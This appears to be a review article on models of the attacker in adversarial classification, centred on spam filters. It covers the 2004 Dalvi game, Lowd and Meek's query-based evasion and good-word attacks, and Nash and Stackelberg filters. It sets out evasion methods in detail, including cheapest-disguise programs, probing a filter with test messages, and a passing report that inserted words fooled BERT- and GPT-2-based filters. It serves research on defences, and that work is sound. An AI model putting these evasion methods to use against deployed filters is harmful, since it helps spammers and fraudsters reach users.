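# Models of the attacker in adversarial classification: game theory, adversarial risk analysis and other approaches

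## Classifiers, attackers and what a model of the attacker must specify

Adversarial classification is the problem of sorting inputs into classes when someone alters the inputs so that the classifier mislabels them. Spammers do this to get past mail filters, malware writers to get past virus scanners, and fraudsters to get past systems that monitor bank transactions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that the face recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits in the second half of 2020. Some of these attempts used masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of other people.

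Machine learning usually assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use resemble the examples it learned from. An attacker breaks that assumption by changing the inputs in ways that depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which named the problem, notes that methods designed for data that drift over time do not account for this dependence.

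*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how the cycle ran in spam. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. To anticipate the next move, a defender needs a model of the attacker, and research traditions have built very different ones. Game theorists usually treat the attacker as a fully informed player. Work on image classifiers assumes the worst case within a fixed set of alterations. Adversarial risk analysis forecasts the opponent's choices when the defender is uncertain about the opponent. Research on scoring rules deals with applicants who consider whether looking better on paper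 is worth the money or effort.

### Classification as a decision

A classifier reads features, the numbers computed from an input, such as which words an email contains. From past examples it estimates P(y | x), the probability of class y given features x. Then it has to pick a label, and this second step is a decision, because one kind of error may cost more than another. A job offer lost in the spam folder does more harm than an advertisement in the inbox. Utility, a number stating how much an agent values an outcome, captures the difference. Write U(ŷ, y) for the defender's utility when the filter gives label ŷ to a message whose true class is y. The best label is the ŷ that maximises the expected utility

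U(ŷ, spam) × P(spam | x) + U(ŷ, innocent) × P(innocent | x).

If every correct label is worth 1 and every error 0, the best rule is to choose the more probable class, referred to here as the standard rule. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a different work from the 2004 paper of the same name, also tried unequal penalties for errors in its spam experiments. A correct label scored 1, delivering spam scored −1, and blocking innocent mail scored −2, −5 or −10. With these scores, the filter should flag a message only when the probability of spam exceeds 60%, 75% or 85% respectively.

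A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or most neural networks, learns P(y | x) directly. A generative classifier learns how common each class is, P(y), and what its members look like, P(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule to get P(y | x). The difference matters when there is an attacker, because a generative spam filter includes an explicit model of unaltered spam, which the defender can adjust for the attacks they expect.

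Naive Bayes is the simplest generative classifier and was for years the standard choice for filtering spam. It assumes that features are independent within each class, so that P(x | y) is the product of P(x₁ | y), P(x₂ | y) and so on. It is trained by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The independence assumption is usually false ("bank" and "account" tend to occur together), but the method is fast and often accurate.

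In a simple example, a filter looks at only two words, and spam and innocent mail are equally likely. "Prize" appears in 80% of spam and 20% of innocent mail, and "meeting" appears in 10% of spam and 80% of innocent mail. Within each class the two words occur independently, so the naive assumption holds exactly for this mail.

| Message contains | Share of spam | Share of innocent mail | Probability of spam | Standard rule |
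|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 72% | 4% | 95% | flag |
| neither word | 18% | 16% | 53% | flag |
| both words | 8% | 16% | 33% | deliver |
| "meeting" only | 2% | 64% | 3% | deliver |

Each word's presence or absence multiplies the odds of spam by a fixed amount. "Prize" multiplies them by 4 and its absence divides them by 4, while "meeting" divides them by 8 and its absence multiplies them by 4.5. "Meeting" outweighs "prize" whether it is present or absent, so the standard rule flags every message without "meeting" and delivers the rest. The filter catches 90% of spam and delivers 80% of innocent mail, which makes it 85% accurate. Messages with neither word are only slightly more likely to be spam than not, and a defender who set the penalty for blocking innocent mail at 2 would let them through.

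### Evasion

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. For instance, a spammer might poison a filter by filling messages with ordinary business words, so that when users report the messages as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Only evasion matters for the two-word filter.

Spammers can alter their own messages but not anyone else's. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) considers only attacks of this kind, in which the attacker changes only malicious inputs, and calls them integrity-violation attacks. Security taxonomies use the term more broadly, for any attack that manipulates a system's predictions to serve the attacker, as opposed to attacks that make the system unusable or extract private information from it. The narrower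 definition makes the defender's task much easier, because a fixed filter makes the same errors on legitimate mail as before, and clean training data remain a reliable guide to what legitimate mail looks like.

Suppose spammers now insert "meeting" into every spam message that lacks it. This cuts the filter's odds that such a message is spam by a factor of 36. The estimated probability of spam drops from 95% to 33% for a message with "prize" and from 53% to 3% for one without, so the filter delivers all the spam. It still blocks the 20% of innocent messages that lack "meeting", so its accuracy falls to 40%. The defender would do better to deliver everything, which would be right half the time.

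### What the model has to fix

The fall to 40% rests on assumptions about the spammers, and a model of the attacker has to state each of them.

A model of the attacker must specify, among other things, the attacker's goal. A spammer may want only to get messages delivered. Dalvi and colleagues express this goal as a utility that is positive when a malicious input gets through, negative when the classifier stops it, and zero for innocent inputs, however they are classified. Other attackers may target one particular victim or, where there are more than two classes, need one particular wrong label.

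Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the classifier's outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. A typical grey-box attacker knows which features the filter uses and what kind of algorithm it runs, collects similar mail, trains a substitute filter on it and tests messages on the substitute before sending them.

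Few real attackers have white-box access. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks assume a great deal, but justify studying them as a test against the worst case. White-box and black-box access probably differ less than their names suggest. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli point out that every attacker must at least know what sort of detector they face, because padding a malicious program with code that never runs is useless against a detector that watches how programs behave. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of research on what attackers know, finds the usual labels too coarse and also counts access to data, computing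 resources and the code that set up the model as part of the attacker's knowledge. To get past the two-word filter, a spammer needs to know only that "meeting" gets mail delivered, and could learn this by sending a few test messages to their own account.

The model must also specify which alterations are feasible. If spammers could delete "prize" but not add "meeting", the attack would fail against the standard rule, which flags messages with neither word, and accuracy would stay at 85%. Deletion would still work against the more lenient filter, which has a penalty of 2. The limits are stricter in other domains. A malware author, for example, can only make changes that leave the program able to do its damage.

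Alterations may also cost the attacker something. Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to each change and assume the attacker makes changes only if the gain exceeds their total cost. They reason that spammers will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. Rios Insua and colleagues treat the cost as negligible. This choice determines whether anyone attacks the two-word filter, since a spammer would not insert "meeting" if doing so cost more than a delivered message earns.

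The model must also specify the order of moves. In the spam example above, the defender fixed the filter first and did not change it after the spammers attacked. The defender would face a different problem if it could retrain after seeing the attack, or if it had to choose at the same time as the spammers.

Finally, the defender is rarely sure of any of this, and a model can ignore the uncertainty or represent it. Suppose that spammers insert "meeting" into only a share q of the spam that lacks it. Accuracy is then (85 − 45q)%, and the filter becomes worse than no filter once q exceeds about 78%. A defender who doesn't know q may still know which values are likely.

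### Games and common knowledge

Game theory provides the usual terms for describing choices that depend on each other. It assumes that agents are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected utility. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest expected utility, given what the other side does. Inserting "meeting" is a best response to the two-word filter, provided that adding the word has no downside for the attacker.

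A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The filter and the attack on it are not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender gains by switching the filter off. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. For example, a mail provider that expects spammers to study its filter deploys the one that will do best after they adapt. In a Bayesian game, the players are unsure of each other's type but share a prior distribution over types. For example, some spammers might be able to reword every message while others send a fixed text. The provider cannot tell which type it faces, but both sides agree on how common each type is.

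These solutions generally assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. This is much stronger than both sides knowing the same facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry, each student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but may not know that the others know it too. A Bayesian game relaxes the assumption only partly, because a player's type may be private but the prior over types is still common to both sides.

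Rios Insua and colleagues regard the assumption of common knowledge as untenable in security, where people try to hide what they want and know. Dalvi and colleagues had already conceded that the assumption was unlikely to hold in practice, though they thought each side could roughly guess the other's parameters. Much of the later disagreement between modelling traditions is about how accurate such guesses are and how wrong guesses affect the defender.

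### Losses on real mail

A single word has less effect on filters that use more words than the two-word filter does, but the effect can still be large. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a naive Bayes filter on the UCI spam data, a commonly used public collection of 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. When they added one good word to the spam messages, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%.

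*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* reports a broader test. Rios Insua and colleagues recorded whether each of 54 words was present in each email. Under the standard rule, they trained naive Bayes, logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The attacker could make up to two changes to each spam message by inserting good words or removing bad ones. The accuracies are averages over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

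| Classifier | Accuracy, clean mail | Accuracy, attacked mail | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 11.7 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 24.7 |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 14.1 |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 28.3 |

This test is harsh in some respects. The simulated attacker knows the probabilities that the classifier assigns and faces no penalty for changing values. It also edits the 54 yes-or-no values, which is easier than rewriting a message that must still persuade someone. The test is more lenient in another respect, because the attacker can change at most two words.

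The ranking of the four classifiers reverses under attack. The random forest drops from best to worst and naive Bayes becomes the best, although its lead over the neural network is smaller than the spread of its own results across the ten splits. This suggests that accuracy on clean mail is a poor guide to choosing a filter against spammers who adapt, though one dataset cannot establish that accurate classifiers are fragile in general. Labelling every message innocent would be 60.6% accurate on this collection, so the attacked random forest is less than six points better than no filter. Because the attack changes only spam, the forest's 28.3-point loss of accuracy means that roughly 72% of all spam is now delivered when it would previously have been caught.

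## The 2004 spam-filter game with full knowledge on both sides

In their 2004 paper *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi and colleagues proposed that a defender who can work out how spammers will alter their messages can build a filter that accounts for the changes. They treated spam filtering as a game and calculated one exchange of moves. The defender first trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody were attacking it. The attacker then finds the best way to alter each spam message against that filter, and the defender switches to the filter that does best against the altered messages. Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to this paper and to Lowd and Meek's 2005 work, which disputed its main assumption.

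### Utilities and costs

The defender's utility is U(ŷ, y), as before, but measuring a feature may also have a cost. This cost is negligible for email, but Dalvi and colleagues also had counter-terrorism in mind, where measurement can require large numbers of staff. The attacker receives utility U_A(ŷ, y) and incurs a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′. The cost of turning message x into x′, W(x, x′), is the sum of these costs over all changed features.

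Write C for the filter and A(x) for the message that the attacker sends in place of x. The defender maximises the expected value of

U(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured,

and the attacker maximises the expected value of

U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)).

These interests conflict only in part. Blocking legitimate mail hurts the defender without helping the attacker, and the attacker's spending on disguising spam doesn't help the defender.

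Both sides know all of these numbers, and the attacker also knows every probability that the filter has learned. The attacker's only mistake is to believe that the defender is unaware of them and still runs the plain filter. The defender correctly predicts the attack and so makes the last move.

### The cheapest alteration that works

Naive Bayes simplifies the attacker's problem because each feature adds its own term to the log-odds of spam:

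log [P(spam | x) / P(innocent | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)].

The filter flags a message when this sum exceeds a threshold, which depends on the defender's utilities:

threshold = log { [U(innocent, innocent) − U(spam, innocent)] / [U(spam, spam) − U(innocent, spam)] }.

The gap of a message is its log-odds minus the threshold, which is zero under the standard rule. The filter flags messages with a positive gap. In the two-word filter, using natural logarithms, a message containing only "prize" has a gap of log 4 + log 4.5, or about 2.89. A message with neither word has a gap of 0.12.

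To get a flagged message delivered, the attacker must lower its log-odds by at least the gap. Let δ(i, xᵢ′) equal 1 if the attacker changes feature i to xᵢ′ and 0 if not, and let Δ(i, xᵢ′) be the resulting fall in log-odds. The cheapest successful alteration solves an integer program:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) δ(i, xᵢ′)

subject to Σ Δ(i, xᵢ′) δ(i, xᵢ′) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature.

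Inserting "meeting" lowers the log-odds by log 36, or about 3.58, which is enough to get either kind of flagged message past the filter. Deleting "prize" lowers them by 2.77, just short of the 2.89 required for a message with only "prize". The solution is therefore to insert "meeting", no matter how much easier it would be to delete "prize".

With thousands of words the choice is much harder. It is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one must pack enough value at the lowest weight, and it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w units when only the first i features may change. Then

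F(i, w) = minimum over xᵢ′ of [ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + F(i − 1, w − Δ(i, xᵢ′)) ].

For each possible value of feature i, the attacker adds the cost of switching to it, which is zero for the present value, to the minimum cost of closing the rest of the gap with the remaining features, and then picks the smallest total. F is zero once the gap is closed and infinite if the features run out first. If the program stores every result, its running time is at most proportional to the gap, in rounded units, times the total number of feature values. Finer rounding makes the answer more precise but the calculation slower.

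The attacker sends the disguised message only if its cost is below the gain from delivery, U_A(innocent, spam) − U_A(spam, spam), and otherwise sends the original. Some spam is so blatant that any successful disguise would cost at least as much as the gain. The attacker can often identify these messages without running the program, by checking whether the most cost-effective single change lowers the log-odds too little per unit of cost.

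### The defender's reply

Because the attacker alters only spam, the defender can keep every quantity in Bayes' rule except P(x′ | spam), which becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

This sum is over the originating inputs, which are the unaltered messages that x′ could have come from. They include x′ itself if the attacker would have sent it unchanged. The defender then chooses the label with the highest expected utility, as before.

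Suppose the defender of the two-word filter knows that every spammer adds "meeting" to any message that lacks it. Then 80% of spam arrives with both words, because 8% contained both originally and 72% contained only "prize".

| Message received | Share of spam after the attack | Share of innocent mail | Probability of spam | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 0% | 4% | 0% | deliver |
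| neither word | 0% | 16% | 0% | deliver |
| both words | 80% | 16% | 83% | flag |
| "meeting" only | 20% | 64% | 24% | deliver |

The new filter flags only messages with both words. It catches 80% of spam and delivers 84% of innocent mail, so it is 82% accurate, whereas the old filter was 40% accurate against the same attack. It also blocks less innocent mail than the old filter, because a message without "meeting" must now be innocent.

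In a realistic filter, checking every possible spam message to see whether the attacker would turn it into x′ would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search with two observations. First, an attacker who minimises costs makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must get the message flagged again. Second, if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for a version of that message with only some of the changes made, provided that changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly. The defender can therefore find the relevant changes by undoing one feature at a time. Counting only the original messages that are a single change away from x′ underestimates the sum, but this estimate worked well in their experiments.

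### Why they did not compute an equilibrium

The new filter is a best response to spammers who insert "meeting", but they no longer have a reason to insert it, because a message with only "prize" now gets through unaltered. If spammers stop altering their mail, the filter catches only the 8% of spam that contained both words from the start, and accuracy falls to 46%. The filter and the attack are therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

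| Accuracy | Spammers insert "meeting" | Spammers alter nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 40% | 85% |
| New filter | 82% | 46% |

Once the spammers stop inserting "meeting", the defender does better by restoring the original filter, and then inserting the word benefits them again. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) object that each player in the 2004 model can adapt only once, and compute Nash equilibria for a similar game.

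Dalvi and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing so, one of which was the size of the problem. A filter labels every possible message, so with n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ filters. With two words as features there are 16 filters, and with ten the number of filters has 309 digits. The best algorithms they knew for such games take time exponential in the number of strategies, and that number is doubly exponential in the number of features.

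Their other reason was that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally. They considered this highly unrealistic, and noted that standard game theory gives no guidance when the opponent plays differently. This argument is less convincing because their own defender also relies on an attacker who finds the exact optimum, though against the old filter.

"Adversarial Classification" states one theorem on equilibria. If every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The result has little practical use because the number of possible messages doubles with every added word and both sides would need to know the exact probability of each message.

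### Results on two email collections

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. They gave the defender a payoff of 1 for each correct label, −1 for delivering spam, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. With these penalties, the filter should flag a message only if the probability of spam exceeds about 85%, 98% or 99.8%, respectively.

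The attacker gained 20 from each delivered spam message and could disguise it in one of three ways. In the first scenario, they added words at a cost of 1 each, so up to 20 words were worth adding. In the second, they paid 0.1 per character added. In the third, they replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per word. These are the results on Ling-Spam with a penalty of 10:

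| Attack | Spam missed by plain naive Bayes (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the attacker added words, the plain filter missed all the spam and still blocked two legitimate messages. This made it worse than no filter, as was also true of the two-word filter under attack. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate mail and caught as much spam as the plain filter had before the attack. Average utility per message, which can be at most 1, works out at 0.93 for the plain filter before the attack, 0.66 under attack, and 0.94 for the adversary-aware filter. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the plain filter's average utility under attack was negative.

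The gains at the highest penalty, 1,000, are less reliable than they look. Average utility under the added-words attack rises from 0.32 with the plain filter to 0.89 with the adversary-aware filter, but about 60% of that increase comes from one legitimate message that only the adversary-aware filter delivered.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated attacker did exactly what the adversary-aware filter assumed, so the experiment measures the value of correct knowledge about the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such knowledge was unlikely and left imprecise knowledge to future work. The later paper *Adversarial classification* (2018) tested the common-knowledge solution against attackers whose beliefs about the risk of detection differed from those the defender assumed. The solution did worse when the differences were large. Rios Insua and colleagues replace certainty about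 the attack with probabilities, and their formula reduces to the 2004 one when every possible attack has a probability of 0 or 1.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds on Ling-Spam, with an attack that added words. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the defender then adapted to the new attack. The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never stabilized, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. When spammers add good words, those words become signs of spam, so the next attack leaves them out. They then stop being signs of spam, and the attack after that brings them back. The two-word filter would cycle in the same way.

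### Attackers who have to learn the filter

Lowd and Meek rejected the assumption of full knowledge and asked how many test messages an attacker would need to learn enough about the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it delivers, and can submit any other message to see its label. The attacker also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, and a cost function that scores departures from it, and wants to find the lowest-cost message that the filter delivers. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if some method always finds this message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description. A class is k-learnable if some method, under the same limit on queries, always finds a delivered message whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

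The definition does not require the attacker to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek studied linear filters such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. For continuous features, they proved that an attacker can get as close as they like to the minimum cost, provided that cost grows in proportion to each change. The attacker starts with one flagged message and one delivered message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the label switches. This yields two messages that differ in a single feature and lie on either side of the boundary. The attacker then varies each feature separately to see how far it must move before the label changes, which reveals its relative weight. The best attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

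Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, and thus probably infeasible in large cases. In the original two-word filter, "prize" has a weight but can never change the label, because "meeting" always outweighs it. Yet if all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Starting from the delivered message, they undo every unnecessary difference from the ideal message, and replace two changes with one wherever the result still gets through. Suppose that no such step is left and that a solution with fewer than half as many changes exists. The most helpful change in that solution would then be worth more than the two least helpful changes in the attacker's message combined, so the attacker could still replace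 those two with it, which contradicts the assumption that no step is left.

To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), on 500,000 user-labelled Hotmail messages. The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words out of almost 290,000 features. The median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. These were 14% and 17% above the minimum, and no disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, but restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000 with only a few more word changes. The figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a starting pair of messages.

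Spammers can save queries by learning one list of good words and using it for many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam delivered:

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
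| Search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guessed words were common in news articles or online discussions and rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

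These results weaken the objection to Dalvi and colleagues as much as they support it. Attackers do not start with full knowledge, but against a fixed linear filter they can do nearly as well without it. Lowd and Meek's theorems still assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended their result for continuous features to filters for which either the flagged or the delivered region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The method searches directly for a disguise that changes the message little, without estimating the boundary, and on linear filters one version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's.

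The choice of defence can still depend on whether the attacker knows the filter or has to learn it. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) considers a filter that may withhold its answer on a limited share of inputs. Withholding answers near the boundary hinders an attacker who knows the filter and wants to slip just past it, but helps one who is still learning, because every refusal reveals that the boundary is close. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to learn the boundary to within an error ε grows roughly as 1/ε if the refusals are random, but only as log(1/ε) if they cluster at the boundary. For linear filters on many well-behaved distributions, the difference disappears because the labels alone reveal the boundary. Lowd and Meek had similarly warned in 2005 that deliberate errors near the boundary might reveal to attackers how close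 they were.

Inserted words remain a threat to filters much more complex than naive Bayes. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) found that filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2 were susceptible to words that had fooled a simpler classifier.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers added the words they could find quickly, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam and maximum entropy almost 100% less. After retraining on messages that contained such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Dalvi and colleagues' defender calculates in advance how often each message will turn up as spam once the attacker adapts, while a defender who retrains estimates this from actual attacks. Retraining requires no knowledge of the attacker's utilities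 or costs, but some spam gets through before the filter catches up, and the defender must retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

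## Spam filtering as a Nash, Stackelberg or Bayesian game

Dalvi and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium, partly because there were too many possible filters to search. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) avoids this problem by describing a filter by its weights, which can take any value, instead of by the label it gives to each possible message. An equilibrium is then a point in a continuous space, and calculus can help to find it. Over the next few years, Brückner, Scheffer and their co-authors analysed games in which both sides move at once, games in which the defender moves first, and games in which the defender is unsure what the senders want.

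### What each side pays

The filter computes a score wᵀx for each message x by adding up the weights w of its features, and flags the message if the score is positive. Each of the n training messages xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The defender's opponent is a single player who stands for everyone who sends mail, and who replaces each xᵢ with an altered message xᵢ′. The defender chooses w to minimise

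D(w, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ L(wᵀxᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ_D / 2) ‖w‖²,

and the senders choose the altered messages to minimise

S(w, x′) = Σᵢ bᵢ M(wᵀxᵢ′) + (ρ_S / 2n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖².

L and M are loss functions, which measure how bad a given score is for the defender and the senders, respectively. The factors aᵢ and bᵢ give the importance of message i to each side, and each set of factors adds up to 1. The last term in each line is a regulariser, a penalty on extreme choices. For the defender, it discourages large weights that fit quirks of the training mail. For the senders, it discourages moving a message far from its original form. Dalvi and colleagues also penalised the attacker for changes, but here the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so several small changes are penalised less than one large change. The constants ρ_D and ρ_S set the strength of the two penalties.

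A common choice for L is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), with log(1 + e^score) as M. The senders' loss is close to zero for a message with a very negative score and rises as the filter rates the message as more likely to be spam. This loss applies to legitimate senders too, since the publisher of a newsletter also loses when a filter blocks the newsletter.

This game need not be zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss need not be the other's gain. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while a mail provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms, so their aims conflict but are not exact opposites. A defender who minimises the worst possible loss, as in the minimax training of image classifiers, prepares for spammers who would harm the filter even at great loss to themselves.

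A 2009 experiment by Brückner and Scheffer suggests that the distinction matters when the two sides have different stakes. They compared their Nash filter with a version in which the two sides' losses were exact opposites. When every message mattered equally to both sides, the version with opposite losses did slightly better on 65,000 public emails, and the two filters did not differ significantly on 40,000 private ones. In a second test, the provider paid to store each message it did not flag, in proportion to its file size, while spammers cared equally about every spam message. The Nash filter then offered the best trade-off between storage costs and delivery of legitimate mail at almost every threshold.

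### Both sides move at once

In a static game, the defender picks w and the senders pick their alterations without seeing each other's choice. If the game has several Nash equilibria, the defender may play its part of one while the senders play their part of another, and the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for either side. The defender therefore needs to know that there is only one equilibrium. The 2009 paper included a theorem giving conditions for this, but Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) replaced it with a theorem that has stricter conditions.

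At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Uniqueness takes more:

- The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as the logistic pair does.
- The price of altering one message must not depend on how the senders alter the others, unless both sides attach the same importance to each message.
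- The regularisers must be strong enough. With logistic losses, it is sufficient that

ρ_D ρ_S ≥ n Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ.

If all messages matter equally, every aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/n and the right-hand side is 1, so the defender needs ρ_D ≥ 1/ρ_S. The easier it is for senders to change their messages, the more the defender must restrain the filter's weights. Roughly, the regularisers must pull each side towards its own preferred choice more strongly than the opponent's moves can pull it away.

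The bound seems somewhat stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from random starting points and always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and even when the product of the two constants was up to four times too small. With larger violations, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

The filter at the equilibrium of the logistic game is called Nash logistic regression. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) is trained to keep each class at least a fixed margin from the boundary between them, and its loss has a kink where that margin begins. The theorem requires smooth losses, so for the Nash SVM, Brückner and colleagues joined the straight parts of a similar loss with a piece of a cosine curve. The same bound then guarantees a unique equilibrium if the inequality is strict.

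Even a unique equilibrium is not always worth playing. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give three conditions under which it is the defender's best course:

- The senders are rational and play the equilibrium too.
- There is only one equilibrium.
- The senders have no information about the filter when they choose their alterations.

They warn that if any of these conditions fails, the defender has no guarantee and may be unwise to play the equilibrium. Both sides must also know each other's cost functions, an assumption of common knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues also made. The condition on information is especially doubtful for spam, because spammers can send test messages to their own accounts.

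### How the Nash filters performed

Brückner and colleagues tested the filters on four collections of dated emails. The collections held 169,612 messages from a mail provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 from the researchers' own accounts, and 75,496 from the TREC 2007 spam benchmark. They trained each filter on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail. They measured performance with the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

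In one experiment, the simulated senders either left their mail unchanged or modified it according to the equilibrium strategy. The scores are averages over 100 runs.

| Collection | Logistic regression, no attack | Logistic regression, attack | Nash version, no attack | Nash version, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
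| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash version always scores higher under attack, but it can lose more without an attack than it gains under one. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.033 lower without an attack and only 0.013 higher with one. A defender who wanted the highest average score would therefore choose it only if the probability of an attack were above about 72%. This threshold is about 65% for the private mail and roughly 15% for the other two collections. The Nash SVM offers a better trade-off, since without an attack it scores 0.016 below the ordinary SVM on the provider's mail and at most 0.004 below it elsewhere.

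As in the 2004 experiments, the simulated attackers did what the defender expected. Brückner and colleagues called this setting "semi-artificial" because they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium. They therefore also tested the filters on later mail, split into 20 consecutive blocks per collection. Across the 80 blocks, the Nash SVM did significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and significantly worse in 2. Nash logistic regression did better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 and worse in 5. Both Nash filters also usually did better than an SVM trained for the worst case in which spammers delete up to 25 words from each message.

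This is better evidence, because real senders wrote the later mail. But restrained weights might also cope better with changes that have nothing to do with spam filters, so the result does not prove that the filters correctly anticipated spammers. The advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months. It also shrank as the number of training messages rose towards 3,200, so a provider with millions of labelled messages might gain little. One of the two algorithms for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

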